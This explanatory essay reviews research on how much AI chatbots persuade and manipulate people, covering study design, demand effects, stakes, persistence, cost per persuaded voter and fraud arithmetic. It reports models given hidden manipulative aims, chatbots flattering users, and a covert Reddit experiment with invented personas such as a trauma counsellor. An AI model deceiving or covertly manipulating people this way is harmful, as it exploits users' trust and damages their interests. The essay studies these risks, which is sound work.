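Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered subjects including voting systems, energy, taxes and chatbot behaviour. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. Nobody instructed the models to persuade, so the experiment measured how much ordinary chatbots influence people who use them as discussion partners.

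For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change of opinion after the AI conversations with the change in the original poll. The two changes were positively associated, both for the proposals on American politics (*p* = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (*p* = 0.01). Among people who had talked about travel, there was no significant association (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). This suggests that discussing the topic produced the association. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing, because the travel group was only a third as large and its averages were less precise.

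A positive association can also include exceptions. An AI could move opinion in the same direction as the polls on 50 proposals and in the opposite direction on 15, and the overall result might still be reassuring. Random error in both sets of averages also makes the comparison less precise, although Hewitt and colleagues point out that this error probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

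One clear difference from deliberation was that the AI conversations did not bring opinions closer together. The polls had reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas the AI conversations left it practically unchanged (+0.03). The spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the AI conversations, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots are more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

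Deliberative polls are an imperfect standard. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. An AI might also give people better information than the poll did, in which case a mismatch would count against it unfairly. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

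The standard is also limited to harm to public debate, which an AI may damage by moving opinion away from what deliberation would produce. People seldom lose money or health by changing their minds about a policy such as ranked-choice voting. The standard can't be applied to private decisions, such as whether a widow should put her savings into a certain fund, because no citizens' assembly has deliberated on them. For those decisions, researchers need to know how the person fared.

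### Asking people later whether they are better off

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to discuss a personal matter with an AI or to have a casual conversation with it, and contacted them again weeks later. Most of those who received advice reported following it, but they had no lasting advantage in well-being over the comparison group.

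This design measures something close to b × v directly. The researchers do not have to classify anyone's choice as good or bad, because people whose lives get worse should report lower well-being. Ethics committees can approve it because the AI is meant to help, and millions of people already ask chatbots for this kind of advice. It could therefore reveal unintended harm, such as a friendship ruined by advice that sounded sensible.

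This measure is insensitive, though, because well-being depends on work, sleep, health and much else, and one conversation is a small part of anyone's month. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.25 points. Advice that lowered the well-being of one person in a hundred by 5 points would change the average by only 0.05 points and almost certainly go undetected. People may also misreport whether they followed the advice, or follow advice to do what they would have done anyway.

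The result still affects how to read the other experiments. If people follow well-meant advice and are no better off for it, then getting someone to act is different from serving her interests, even when no one is trying to exploit her. A high rate of compliance is equally weak evidence of benefit and of harm.

### From small effects to large harms

None of these designs shows AI causing serious harm, and none could while respecting the ethical limits. Anyone who expects serious harm on the strength of such experiments is making an argument from small effects to large ones. It has four premises:

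1. AI changes people's choices in experiments where little is at stake.
2. It can also move people toward choices that are bad for them.
3. Its influence does not disappear when much more is at stake.
4. Outside the laboratory, AI systems will try to move people toward such choices.

If all four are true, AI persuasion will seriously harm some people.

The petition and donation experiments support the first premise well. The quiz is the best evidence for the second, because bad advice reduced what people earned. But the second premise needs some qualification, because quiz takers became more resistant to bad advice as they received more of it, and the extra signatures in the petition experiments came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause.

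The fourth premise is about what companies, criminals and AI systems will do, so persuasion experiments can't establish it. Shen and colleagues' experiment does show that an attempt takes little effort, because they gave GPT-4o its hidden aims through ordinary written instructions, without retraining it.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support. The obvious objection is that people resist more when they have more to lose. Spending an evening checking the charity's accounts makes sense for a decision about £40,000 but not for one about 40 pence. On this view, small choices are easy to influence because they are small, and an effect of 20 points on signatures is weak evidence that people could be persuaded to give up their life savings. Researchers could test part of this by raising the stakes within one experiment, but the bonuses in the first petition experiment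 stopped at £4, and a trend between 50 pence and £4 can't be reliably extrapolated to £40,000.

Defenders of the premise can reply that high stakes do not protect everyone, since fraud victims hand over their life savings, often to people they have never met. High stakes may fail to protect them because people are careful in proportion to the danger they perceive, and fraudsters work to make the danger seem small. Victims believe they are making a safe investment or protecting their account from thieves. Many frauds also start with a modest payment, followed by requests for more, so that no single decision seems to risk everything.

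The reply shows that persuasion can succeed when the stakes are high, but not that AI makes it succeed more often, because the fraudsters in most of these cases were human. It also doesn't show how often persuasion succeeds. Fraudsters approach many people and need only a few of them to pay. The size of the losses doesn't indicate how well the average person resists, because it leaves out everyone who hung up.

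One version of the argument does not need the third premise. An AI that costs each of ten million people £1 does £10 million of damage without facing a difficult target. Small experiments are much better evidence for this kind of harm, because the stakes in the experiment match the real ones. But a society may reasonably worry less about ten million people who each lose £1 than about a thousand people who each lose £10,000, although the total is the same.

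For the larger losses, the average effect in an experiment may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose an AI system talks with a million people and persuades one in a thousand to hand over £5,000. Its 1,000 victims lose £5 million in total, but the treatment effect is only 0.1 percentage points. Even if an ethics committee allowed researchers to repeat those conversations with 1,000 volunteers, there would be a 37% chance that none of them would be persuaded.

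## Which features of the laboratory inflate or shrink the measured effect?

Laboratory conditions distort even the mild effects that researchers may ethically measure. Some make AI look more influential than it would be in ordinary life, and others make it look less so. Volunteers want to be helpful, they spend money the researchers have just given them, and they may doubt that the charity they are asked to support exists. They also meet the AI only once and have no history with it.

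### Participants who want to please the researcher

Participants who guess what the researcher hopes to see may adjust their choices to suit. A neutral comparison chat does not remove this demand effect, because only the persuasive conversation gives them the hint:

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the AI group − demand effect in the comparison group

The error disappears only if the two demand effects are equal.

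de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, put limits on this error by announcing what they wanted instead of hiding it. In seven online experiments, about 19,000 people did standard tasks such as dividing money with a stranger, investing it or pressing keys for pay. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If an open announcement barely changes what people do, a vague hint should change it even less. What people would do without any wish to please then lies somewhere between the results of the two groups. The method assumes that people on the whole comply with such wishes rather than defy them, and that the announcement is a stronger hint than anything the design gives away.

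The gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it could have been due to chance. When the researchers instead told participants that they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations. In one experiment where the same people chose before and after such a request, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

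Suppose a persuasion study applied this method to gifts from a £1 bonus, with these average results:

| Conversation | Told "we expect less" | Told nothing | Told "we expect more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 28p | 30p | 32p |
| Persuasive chat | 39p | 42p | 44p |

The ordinary treatment effect is 42 − 30 = 12 pence. The lower bound assumes that the wish to please inflated the AI's effect as much as possible, so it compares persuaded people who heard "less" with neutral people who heard "more", which gives 39 − 32 = 7 pence. The opposite comparison gives the upper bound, 44 − 28 = 16 pence. The AI therefore raised giving by at least 7 pence, apart from sampling error. Requests for a favour would widen the bounds. If giving ranged from 22 to 40 pence in the neutral group and from 33 to 52 in the persuaded group, depending on the request, the bounds would run from −7 to 30 pence, which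 includes zero.

The published estimates also give a rough idea of how robust the AI results are. If the gap is the same size in both groups and the ordinary answer lies in the middle, the bounds extend one gap on either side of the measured effect. Dividing money with a stranger is the task most like a donation, and there the announcement produced a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Claude's effect of 21.3 pence on gifts to Save the Children is at least 0.43 standard deviations, because amounts between zero and £1 cannot have a standard deviation above 50 pence. A gap of 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore leave the lower bound above zero. The effect on support in the second petition experiment was only 0.15 standard deviations, so the average gap of 0.13 would leave a lower bound close to zero.

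A persuasive chatbot may ask outright for a gift rather than just hint. People outside the laboratory also give in to someone who plainly wants something from them, so giving in to the chatbot is part of how persuasion works. Only the wish to please the researcher distorts the measured effect. De Quidt and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on pay, where a worker's wish to satisfy an employer may belong to the effect under study.

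#### Do costly choices reduce the problem?

Real money did not reliably make participants less obliging in experiments by de Quidt and colleagues. They randomly made some choices real and others hypothetical, and the announcements and requests moved people about equally in both groups. Pay did seem to matter in the key-pressing task, where requests for a favour moved unpaid participants about 3.5 times as much as those earning a cent per 100 points, although the milder announcements showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that their stakes may have been too low to matter, or that people who receive money feel they owe the researcher something. A £1 bonus is therefore weak protection against demand effects, though a larger sum might work better.

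*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites experiments by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. But those experiments used short written scenarios, and people may feel more obliged to act as the researchers expect after a long conversation than after reading a paragraph.

### Bonus money and small stakes

People may part more easily with money they have just received than with money they have earned and made plans for. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran separate experiments on finance, public policy and health. In the financial one, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. After the software locked in their decision, they learned that they had a $1 bonus, which they could keep or invest in the same way. If invested, it could double, stay the same or halve.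 Participants hadn't known about the bonus beforehand, so they couldn't have made plans for it.

Because the comparison group received the same bonus, participants' readiness to spend a windfall does not by itself create a treatment effect. The windfall inflates the effect if a chatbot can persuade people to give it up more easily than their wages, which seems likely. But if almost everyone would gamble the bonus anyway, the chatbot can change few decisions and the effect shrinks. To test which happens, researchers could have half the participants earn the bonus in a tedious task, give it to the other half without warning, and compare the AI's effect in the two halves.

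There is some evidence on the size of the stakes. In their first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave people a bonus of 50 pence, £1, £2 or £4. The AI raised donations by 8 pence on average, and by 12 pence among people with one of the two larger bonuses. If equal numbers received each bonus, the extra gift as a share of the bonus can be worked out:

- Larger bonuses averaged £3, so 12 pence is 4%.
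- Smaller bonuses averaged 75 pence. Their recipients must have given about 4 pence extra to bring the overall average to 8, which is about 5%.

Because the published figures are rounded, the second share could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. With four times as much money at stake, the AI's effect roughly tripled in pence but changed little as a share of the bonus. People did not become noticeably harder to influence over this range of stakes, but predictions about large losses are probably still too high.

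### Participants who doubt the set-up

For their three experiments, Akbulut and colleagues invented civic organisations, investment funds and food supplements. Participants who suspected this no longer faced the choice the researchers intended, which could inflate or shrink the measured effect, depending on what exactly they suspected.

A participant who thought her donation would never be paid out had good reason to keep her bonus whatever the chatbot said. Suppose 30% of each group think this and the chatbot has no effect on their giving. If it raises giving by 10 percentage points among everyone else, the measured effect is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. A participant who thought the researchers would pay her the full bonus anyway could please the chatbot at no cost to herself, which would probably inflate the effect.

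Suspicion can also differ between the groups, because a pushy chatbot may arouse it where an information card does not. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues found that 13.2% of people making financial decisions noticed signs of influence when the assistant had a hidden aim, and 28.9% did when it also had a set of psychological strategies. With about 38 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, manipulation partly undermines itself by making people suspicious, which could happen outside the laboratory too.

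People are also poor at judging whether they have been deceived. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Participants may therefore have had reason to be suspicious even when few of them reported suspicion.

Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, so that they could not look up the invented organisations. This removed a defence that people have at home, where they can search for a charity's name or ring a friend before paying. The restriction may have made the chatbot more effective, although the comparison group could not check anything either.

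Distrust also weakens the method for bounding demand effects. De Quidt and colleagues note that participants who are used to second-guessing researchers may treat an announcement as uninformative and barely react to it, which would make the bounds too narrow.

### What the AI is compared with

Suppose a chatbot promotes a risky fund and 40% of the people who talk with it invest. The table shows how large the chatbot's effect appears when compared with each of four invented comparison groups.

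| Comparison group | Share who invest | Effect of the AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 15% | 25 points | 3.8 |
| Neutral chat | 18% | 22 points | 3.0 |
| Good leaflet for the fund | 30% | 10 points | 1.6 |
| Skilled human salesperson | 35% | 5 points | 1.2 |

The size of the measured effect depends on what the AI is compared with. In the expert study, the AI raised agreement with a policy by 12.9 points compared with a neutral chat, while elite debaters raised it by 8.3. Compared with the debaters, the AI's effect was 4.6 points, and either figure would be accurate in a headline.

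Akbulut and colleagues found AI persuasion most effective in finance and least effective in health, perhaps partly because of the comparison group. All three of their experiments compared Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, with information cards that argued for one side. In the health experiment, people who talked with an AI that had a covert goal but no instructions to use manipulative tactics were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. The cards worked unusually well in that experiment, which left the AI less room to outperform them, so the result doesn't show that the AI weakened people's preferences. The health cards contained invented focus group reviews, whereas the financial cards gave analysts' views, and the researchers suspect that participants found the reviews more appealing.

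Other explanations are possible. Participants found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health experiment, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards made it stick closely to the information it was given. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a neutral chat to each experiment.

Experiments that compare AI with humans need human partners, who are not always available. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the software moved people to an AI partner if no human turned up within three minutes, and 66 of the 141 people in the AI group had been moved this way. Assignment to the AI and human groups was therefore not fully random, and people who take part at quiet times may differ from the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues also had to make people wait for human persuaders, but checked that the longer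 wait did not alter the AI's advantage.

The right comparison depends on what a fraudster would do without AI. If he already employs people to write messages, the added harm comes from AI's advantage over those people, and comparing AI with no message at all would exaggerate it. If AI lets him contact people he could never have afforded to reach before, no message is the right baseline, and a comparison with a human salesperson would greatly understate the harm. Many real cases probably involve some of both.

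### Who takes part

The participants in these experiments are mostly adults who do online studies for money and are used to following instructions and reading carefully. When de Quidt and colleagues hid an instruction in a paragraph of text, only about 10% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, missed it. About 65% missed it in an online panel that matched the US population in age, income, sex and region. A chatbot that persuades by making many factual claims should have more influence on people who read them, so experienced participants probably inflate the effect. They do not seem especially eager to please, though, because the Mechanical Turk workers responded to the researchers' announcements and requests about as much as the panel did.

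The average also depends on participants' initial opinions. The AI in the expert study beat human persuaders by 8.7 points among participants a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement, but by 3.7 points among those three-quarters of the way up, perhaps partly because the latter had less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage for the AI in 45 of 49 subgroups, including people of different ages and politics. But everyone in these subgroups had agreed to take part, so we can't tell from them how people who would refuse such a conversation might respond.

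#### Differences between countries

Most of the experiments described so far took place in Britain or the United States, but Akbulut and colleagues recruited 2,762 people in India as well as 3,590 in Britain and 3,749 in the United States. On every measure in all three subjects, results differed between at least two of the countries. Results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most differences between Britain and the United States were not significant. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to act on health and public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

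The tests comparing countries pooled the experimental conditions, so they measure how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much the AI added. They therefore do not show that AI has more power over people in India. Indian participants may simply have been more willing to donate. They also discussed different policies, and their bonus was ₹180, or roughly $2, in both the policy and the financial experiment, whereas Americans had $3 in the first and $1 in the second. The results are a good reason not to apply a British estimate to India, but they do not show how much to adjust it.

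#### People whom researchers leave out

Researchers also leave out the people the public worries about most. The petition and expert studies accepted only adults fluent in English, and ethical rules make it hard to expose children or people in a mental health crisis to a manipulative chatbot. If these people are easier to influence, the measured effect is too small.

Excluding people in crisis from an experiment may leave out a large share of the victims while lowering the average effect by less than a percentage point. Suppose a chatbot sells a worthless product to an extra 2 in every 100 ordinary adults and an extra 30 in every 100 people in crisis, who make up 2% of the population. Among 10,000 people, it gains 196 buyers from the 9,800 ordinary adults and 60 from the 200 people in crisis. An experiment without people in crisis would report an effect of 2 percentage points instead of 2.6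 and miss almost a quarter of the victims.

### What a single conversation leaves out

People may come to trust a companion app they talk with for months, whereas everyone in the expert study talked with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from friends can be unusually effective, so a persuader people already know might do better than their AI did. They also suggest future research on repeated conversations, which could sustain the effects or make them grow.

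Researchers can build a little trust within one session. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants had an adviser whose earlier advice was either helpful or mixed. In the final round, the adviser always disagreed with them and was right half the time. This design isolates the effect of a good record, but the study had only 63 people with a helpful AI and 77 with a mixed one. If about half of each group followed the adviser, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points. A few rounds of good advice are also a poor substitute for months of friendly conversation.

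Longer experiments are possible when the AI is meant to help people. Noels and colleagues describe one by Kumar and others in which chatbots with sociable personalities encouraged people to practise mindfulness over several weeks. Researchers could use the same method to test whether people follow a familiar chatbot's advice more readily than a new one's, without trying to exploit participants.

Familiarity can also work against a manipulator. In the quiz where half of the advice was bad, Claude became worse at misleading people as the questions went on, perhaps because they had caught it giving wrong answers. An AI companion that is honest for a year and then lies once would give its user no such warning. Short experiments therefore probably underestimate the effect of a manipulator that builds trust before it lies, but they could overestimate the effect of one whose lies users learn to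 notice.

#### Repeated attempts

Outside the laboratory, a chatbot that fails to persuade someone can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 30 attempts would persuade 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45% of people. That is almost certainly too high, because someone who has refused 20 times is likely to refuse again. If only 5% of people can be persuaded at all, repeated attempts will never persuade more than 5%. We can't tell from one conversation per person which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

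#### Personal data

An AI that knows a person's fears might choose its arguments better, but the evidence is mixed. Noels and colleagues report that Simchon and others found people judged political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality. Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's targeted political messages were not necessarily more effective than good general ones. Salvi and others found that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent in live debates, and more persuasive when it had a few personal details. Shen and colleagues compared harmful and prosocial aims in *The Hidden Puppet Master* and found that personal details made little visible difference.

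These experiments gave the AI only a short profile. An assistant with access to years of someone's messages would have evidence of when she is tired, whom she trusts and what she has bought. The mixed results suggest that adding someone's age and politics to a prompt does little, but they are weaker evidence of what a detailed history would do.

#### Voice

Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that speech, though it might make an AI seem warmer, would not make it much more persuasive than text. Political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than written ones, and attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not increase persuasion in video conversations. Speech could even weaken an AI that persuades by making many claims, because speaking 300 words takes longer than displaying them. A cloned voice could impersonate a relative, but that danger is separate from the effect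 of a pleasant manner and would need its own experiment.

#### Fewer restraints and chosen targets

Restraining a model in the laboratory makes some measured effects smaller than a manipulator could achieve by removing the restraint, but apparently not all of them. Akbulut and colleagues told a model not to invent information or deceive anyone in one condition, and to use manipulative tactics in another. In the public policy experiment, such tactics appeared in 8.8% of the model's responses in the restrained condition and 30.3% in the manipulative one, yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in their effects on beliefs or behaviour. The manipulative condition had a larger effect on one measure of belief in the financial experiment and on people's preferences in the health experiment.

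The choice of targets may matter more. Experiments assign people to the chatbot at random, whereas a fraudster looks for those most likely to pay. In the earlier example of the worthless product, the same chatbot would gain him 2 to 3 extra buyers per 100 conversations if he contacted people at random, and 30 if he contacted only people in crisis. The actual increase depends on how well he can identify such people, and a company that holds their conversations could probably do that better than a stranger with a list of phone numbers.

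### Why the errors cannot be assumed to cancel

| Feature of the experiment | Likely error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to please the researcher | Inflates the effect | Gaps of 0.13 standard deviations after an announcement and 0.6 after a request |
| Money from a bonus | Probably inflates it | A plausible mechanism |
| Small stakes | Probably inflate predictions about large losses | Extra gifts stayed at about 4% to 5% of bonuses up to £4 |
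| Doubts about the charity or fund | Either direction | Depends on what participants suspect |
| No chance to check claims | Probably inflates it | A plausible mechanism |
| Comparison with silence or a neutral chat | Inflates what AI adds where it replaces human persuaders | 12.9 points against a neutral chat, 4.6 against elite debaters |
| Comparison with persuasive cards | Shrinks the AI's total influence | Unusually effective cards in the health experiment |
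| Attentive paid volunteers | Probably inflate it | Large differences in attention between samples |
| No children or people in crisis | Probably shrinks it | Ethical limits on recruitment |
| One conversation with a stranger | Probably shrinks it | Little direct evidence |
| Few personal details | Shrinks it or makes no difference | Mixed results from short profiles |
| Text only | Unclear | Small differences between video and text |
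| Random choice of targets | Shrinks it | Follows if some people are easier to influence and a manipulator can find them |

Having errors in both directions widens the range of possible real effects without making the middle of that range any more likely. The errors would cancel only if they happened to be equally large, and nobody has measured most of them. Suppose the inflating features together multiply the true effect by anything from 1 to 4, and the shrinking features divide it by anything from 1 to 4. A laboratory effect of 10 points could then correspond to a real effect of anywhere from 2.5 to 40 points.

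The balance between features that inflate the effect and features that shrink it also differs between experiments. Claude raised money for a real charity, and researchers compared it with a neutral chat and with human canvassers. Gemini promoted invented funds and supplements, and researchers compared it with a set of one-sided cards. Even if the errors cancelled out in one study, they might not in the other.

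Careful reading and a wish to please the researchers may slightly raise the measured effect among most volunteers, while the targets missing from the sample are a small group who could each lose a great deal. An experiment could therefore, by luck, estimate the average effect correctly and still badly underestimate the harm.

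## How well do laboratory effects predict effects in the world?

Comparing an experiment's estimate with what happens outside the laboratory can show how far off the estimate is, which a list of the experiment's flaws cannot. Few such comparisons exist for AI persuasion, and most are indirect. They suggest that a persuasive conversation with an AI loses much of its effect on opinions within about a month, and that few people outside a study have such a conversation. Fading effects and low exposure offer little protection against fraud, because a single payment is enough to cause harm.

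### What happened to other results outside the laboratory

The economists Steven Levitt and John List explained why people may behave differently in an experiment. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), they describe the satisfaction that someone gets from an action as a sum:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action a person takes, W is the value of the money it leaves her with, and M is how right or wrong the action feels to her. Both W and M depend on the stakes, v. M also depends on social norms, n, and how closely others are watching, s. In an experiment the stakes are low and a researcher records every choice, so M counts for more and people tend to be more generous than elsewhere. Levitt and List add that the context is unfamiliar and that participants chose to be there.

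List had found such a difference among sports card dealers. When dealers knew they were in an experiment, those who received a generous offer supplied better cards in return. At a real card show, where they did not know anyone was studying them, out-of-town dealers who received a generous offer supplied cards that were barely better.

Under the model, the size of the gap for AI persuasion should depend on what the AI appeals to. A chatbot that describes what a donation would achieve appeals mainly to M, so it may work better while a researcher is watching. A fraudster who promises a profit appeals to W, so his success should depend less on whether his target is being watched, although higher stakes may make the target more careful.

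DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, measured a similar gap for nudges. They compared 26 trials from academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to things like official letters and forms. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the unit trials.

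The academic trials also took place in the field, so artificial conditions do not explain this difference. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of it to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Suppose a nudge really adds 2 points, and many small trials each measure it with a standard error of 3 points. If journals publish only statistically significant increases, the published estimates will all be above about 6 points and will average about 7.

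Dividing every AI result by six would therefore be a mistake. The main AI persuasion experiments had thousands of participants and preregistered plans, which limits this kind of selection. Their effects are more likely to shrink because opinions drift back over time and people outside a study do not have to listen.

### How long the effects last

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reported the experiments in which chatbots changed some people's voting intentions in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the median conversation took about six minutes. Chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris on policy moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. David Rand said in an AFP report published by Vanguard that about a third of the American effect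 remained after a month, which would be a little over 1 point.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the study of 19 models that Simon summarised, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month after its first experiment. Rand's figure for Britain was around half.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested persuasion on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Compared with an unrelated video, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised average support for immigrants' access to college funding by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later, the effect was 0.21 points, or 57% of its original size. The share of people who supported the lower fees initially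 rose by about 13 percentage points, but five weeks later that effect was only about 5 points, or 38% of its original size. Some people probably remained more sympathetic than before but no longer counted as supporters.

Although the studies used different models and issues, together they suggest that much of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts. If the effect kept fading at the same rate, with 39% surviving each month, less than 1% would remain after five months. In the expert study, about 15% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months.

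How long an effect needs to last depends on when the person has to act. A campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before an election, and a fraudster needs his victim to believe him only until she pays. Experimental follow-ups may overstate how long political persuasion lasts, because in a real election an opposing campaign would try to win the same voters back.

### Attention that researchers pay for

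Someone who takes part in a study has already agreed to have the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, participants could leave after two turns and still receive their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so they evidently found the conversations interesting. However, they had come to a website to do paid tasks, whereas a voter who receives a campaign text may be busy with something else.

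Chen and colleagues use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a political message and accepting it. Experiments usually measure acceptance among people who have received the message. To find out whether chatbots threaten elections, Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of getting people to receive a message.

In two experiments, chatbots changed opinions about as much as human persuasion on video did. The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models may be more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven recent models changed political attitudes more than campaign advertisements did, also in survey experiments.

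To estimate the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited users to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If each conversation produces a lasting change of 5 percentage points, as in the first experiment, persuading one voter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering users $1 to take part lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting people through Prolific lowered it to $48. The $53 figure includes people who wrote only one message, and excluding them raises it to about $73.

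Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. They started from the same lasting effect of 5 points from watching a video, then reduced it because participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention. Twelve academics and campaign professionals estimated how much of the effect a YouTube advertisement would keep in the real world. Their median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest figure in the range of 1% to 60%.

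That choice decides which method looks cheaper. At $50 per thousand views, each view costs 5 cents, and an undiscounted view would produce 0.05 persuaded voters. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives:

| Share of the video's effect that survives | Cost per voter persuaded by advertising | Cost per voter persuaded by chatbot, with no discount |
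|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert estimate) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 2% | $50 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% (median estimate) | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 60% (highest estimate) | $1.67 | $48 to $74 |

Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their laboratory effect. At the experts' median estimate of that share, advertising costs a seventh to a tenth as much as chatbots, even though the calculation assumes that chatbots keep their full effect outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. They also noticed that Prolific users engaged with the chatbot more willingly than Meta users, so the effect on Meta users was probably smaller. It is reasonable to discount advertising somewhat but not chatbots, because the chatbot's cost covers only people who wrote to it, while an advertiser also pays for viewers who look away.

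Reaching people at scale is a separate problem. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the same share of 130 million Americans did so, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

Campaigns that text voters directly get similar rates. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the team of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots, counted 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at the firm says that 5% to 10% of people reply. That figure may be higher because it includes replies that went no further, or because it is a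 share of people rather than texts and the firm may have texted some people more than once.

### How ten points become a fraction of a point

To estimate what a laboratory effect would amount to across a population, one can multiply four quantities:

population effect = share reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share that persists

Suppose a conversation raises support for a candidate by 10 percentage points. A campaign texts half of a million voters, 1.7% of those it texts have a conversation, and 40% of the effect is left a month later:

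- 500,000 people receive a text.
- 8,500 have a conversation.
- 850 more of them support the candidate afterwards.
- 340 of those changes are left after a month.

The population effect is 0.034 percentage points, about one three-hundredth of the laboratory result. The table compares this with an assistant that people already use, where one in five people it reaches happens to discuss the election. The 1.7% comes from Parsi's campaign, and the 40% is close to what *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found. The other figures are invented.

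| Setting | Reached | Engage | Effect per conversation | Persists | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, measured at once | 100% | 100% | 10 points | 100% | 10 points |
| Campaign texts, a month later | 50% | 1.7% | 10 points | 40% | 0.034 points |
| Assistant already in use, a month later | 50% | 20% | 10 points | 40% | 0.4 points |

The formula gives the right answer only if each quantity describes the people who got past the previous step. Voters who answer a campaign's text may be lonelier, angrier or more interested in politics than the average paid participant, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller than 10 points. The calculation also leaves out anyone these voters later persuade and any votes the other side wins with its own chatbot.

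The same arithmetic leads to a very different judgement about fraud. Suppose a fraudster texts a million people, 1.7% reply, and his chatbot persuades 1 in 200 of those who reply to send him $10,000. He takes $850,000 from 85 victims. The population effect is only 0.0085 percentage points, a quarter of the campaign's, so the total loss and the number of people who lose more than they can afford are better measures of this harm.

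Low engagement also protects people less from fraud than from political campaigns. A campaign needs many voters, so each one who ignores its text is a loss, whereas most people who ignore a fraudster would not have paid him anyway. When humans wrote the replies, he also had to spend hours on people who answered but never paid. At 5 cents each, the 17,000 conversations would cost him $850. A real fraud would need longer conversations, but it would still make a large profit at 20 times the price.

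### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers posted AI-written replies for months. The AI's personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To personalise the replies, the researchers used another language model to guess each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

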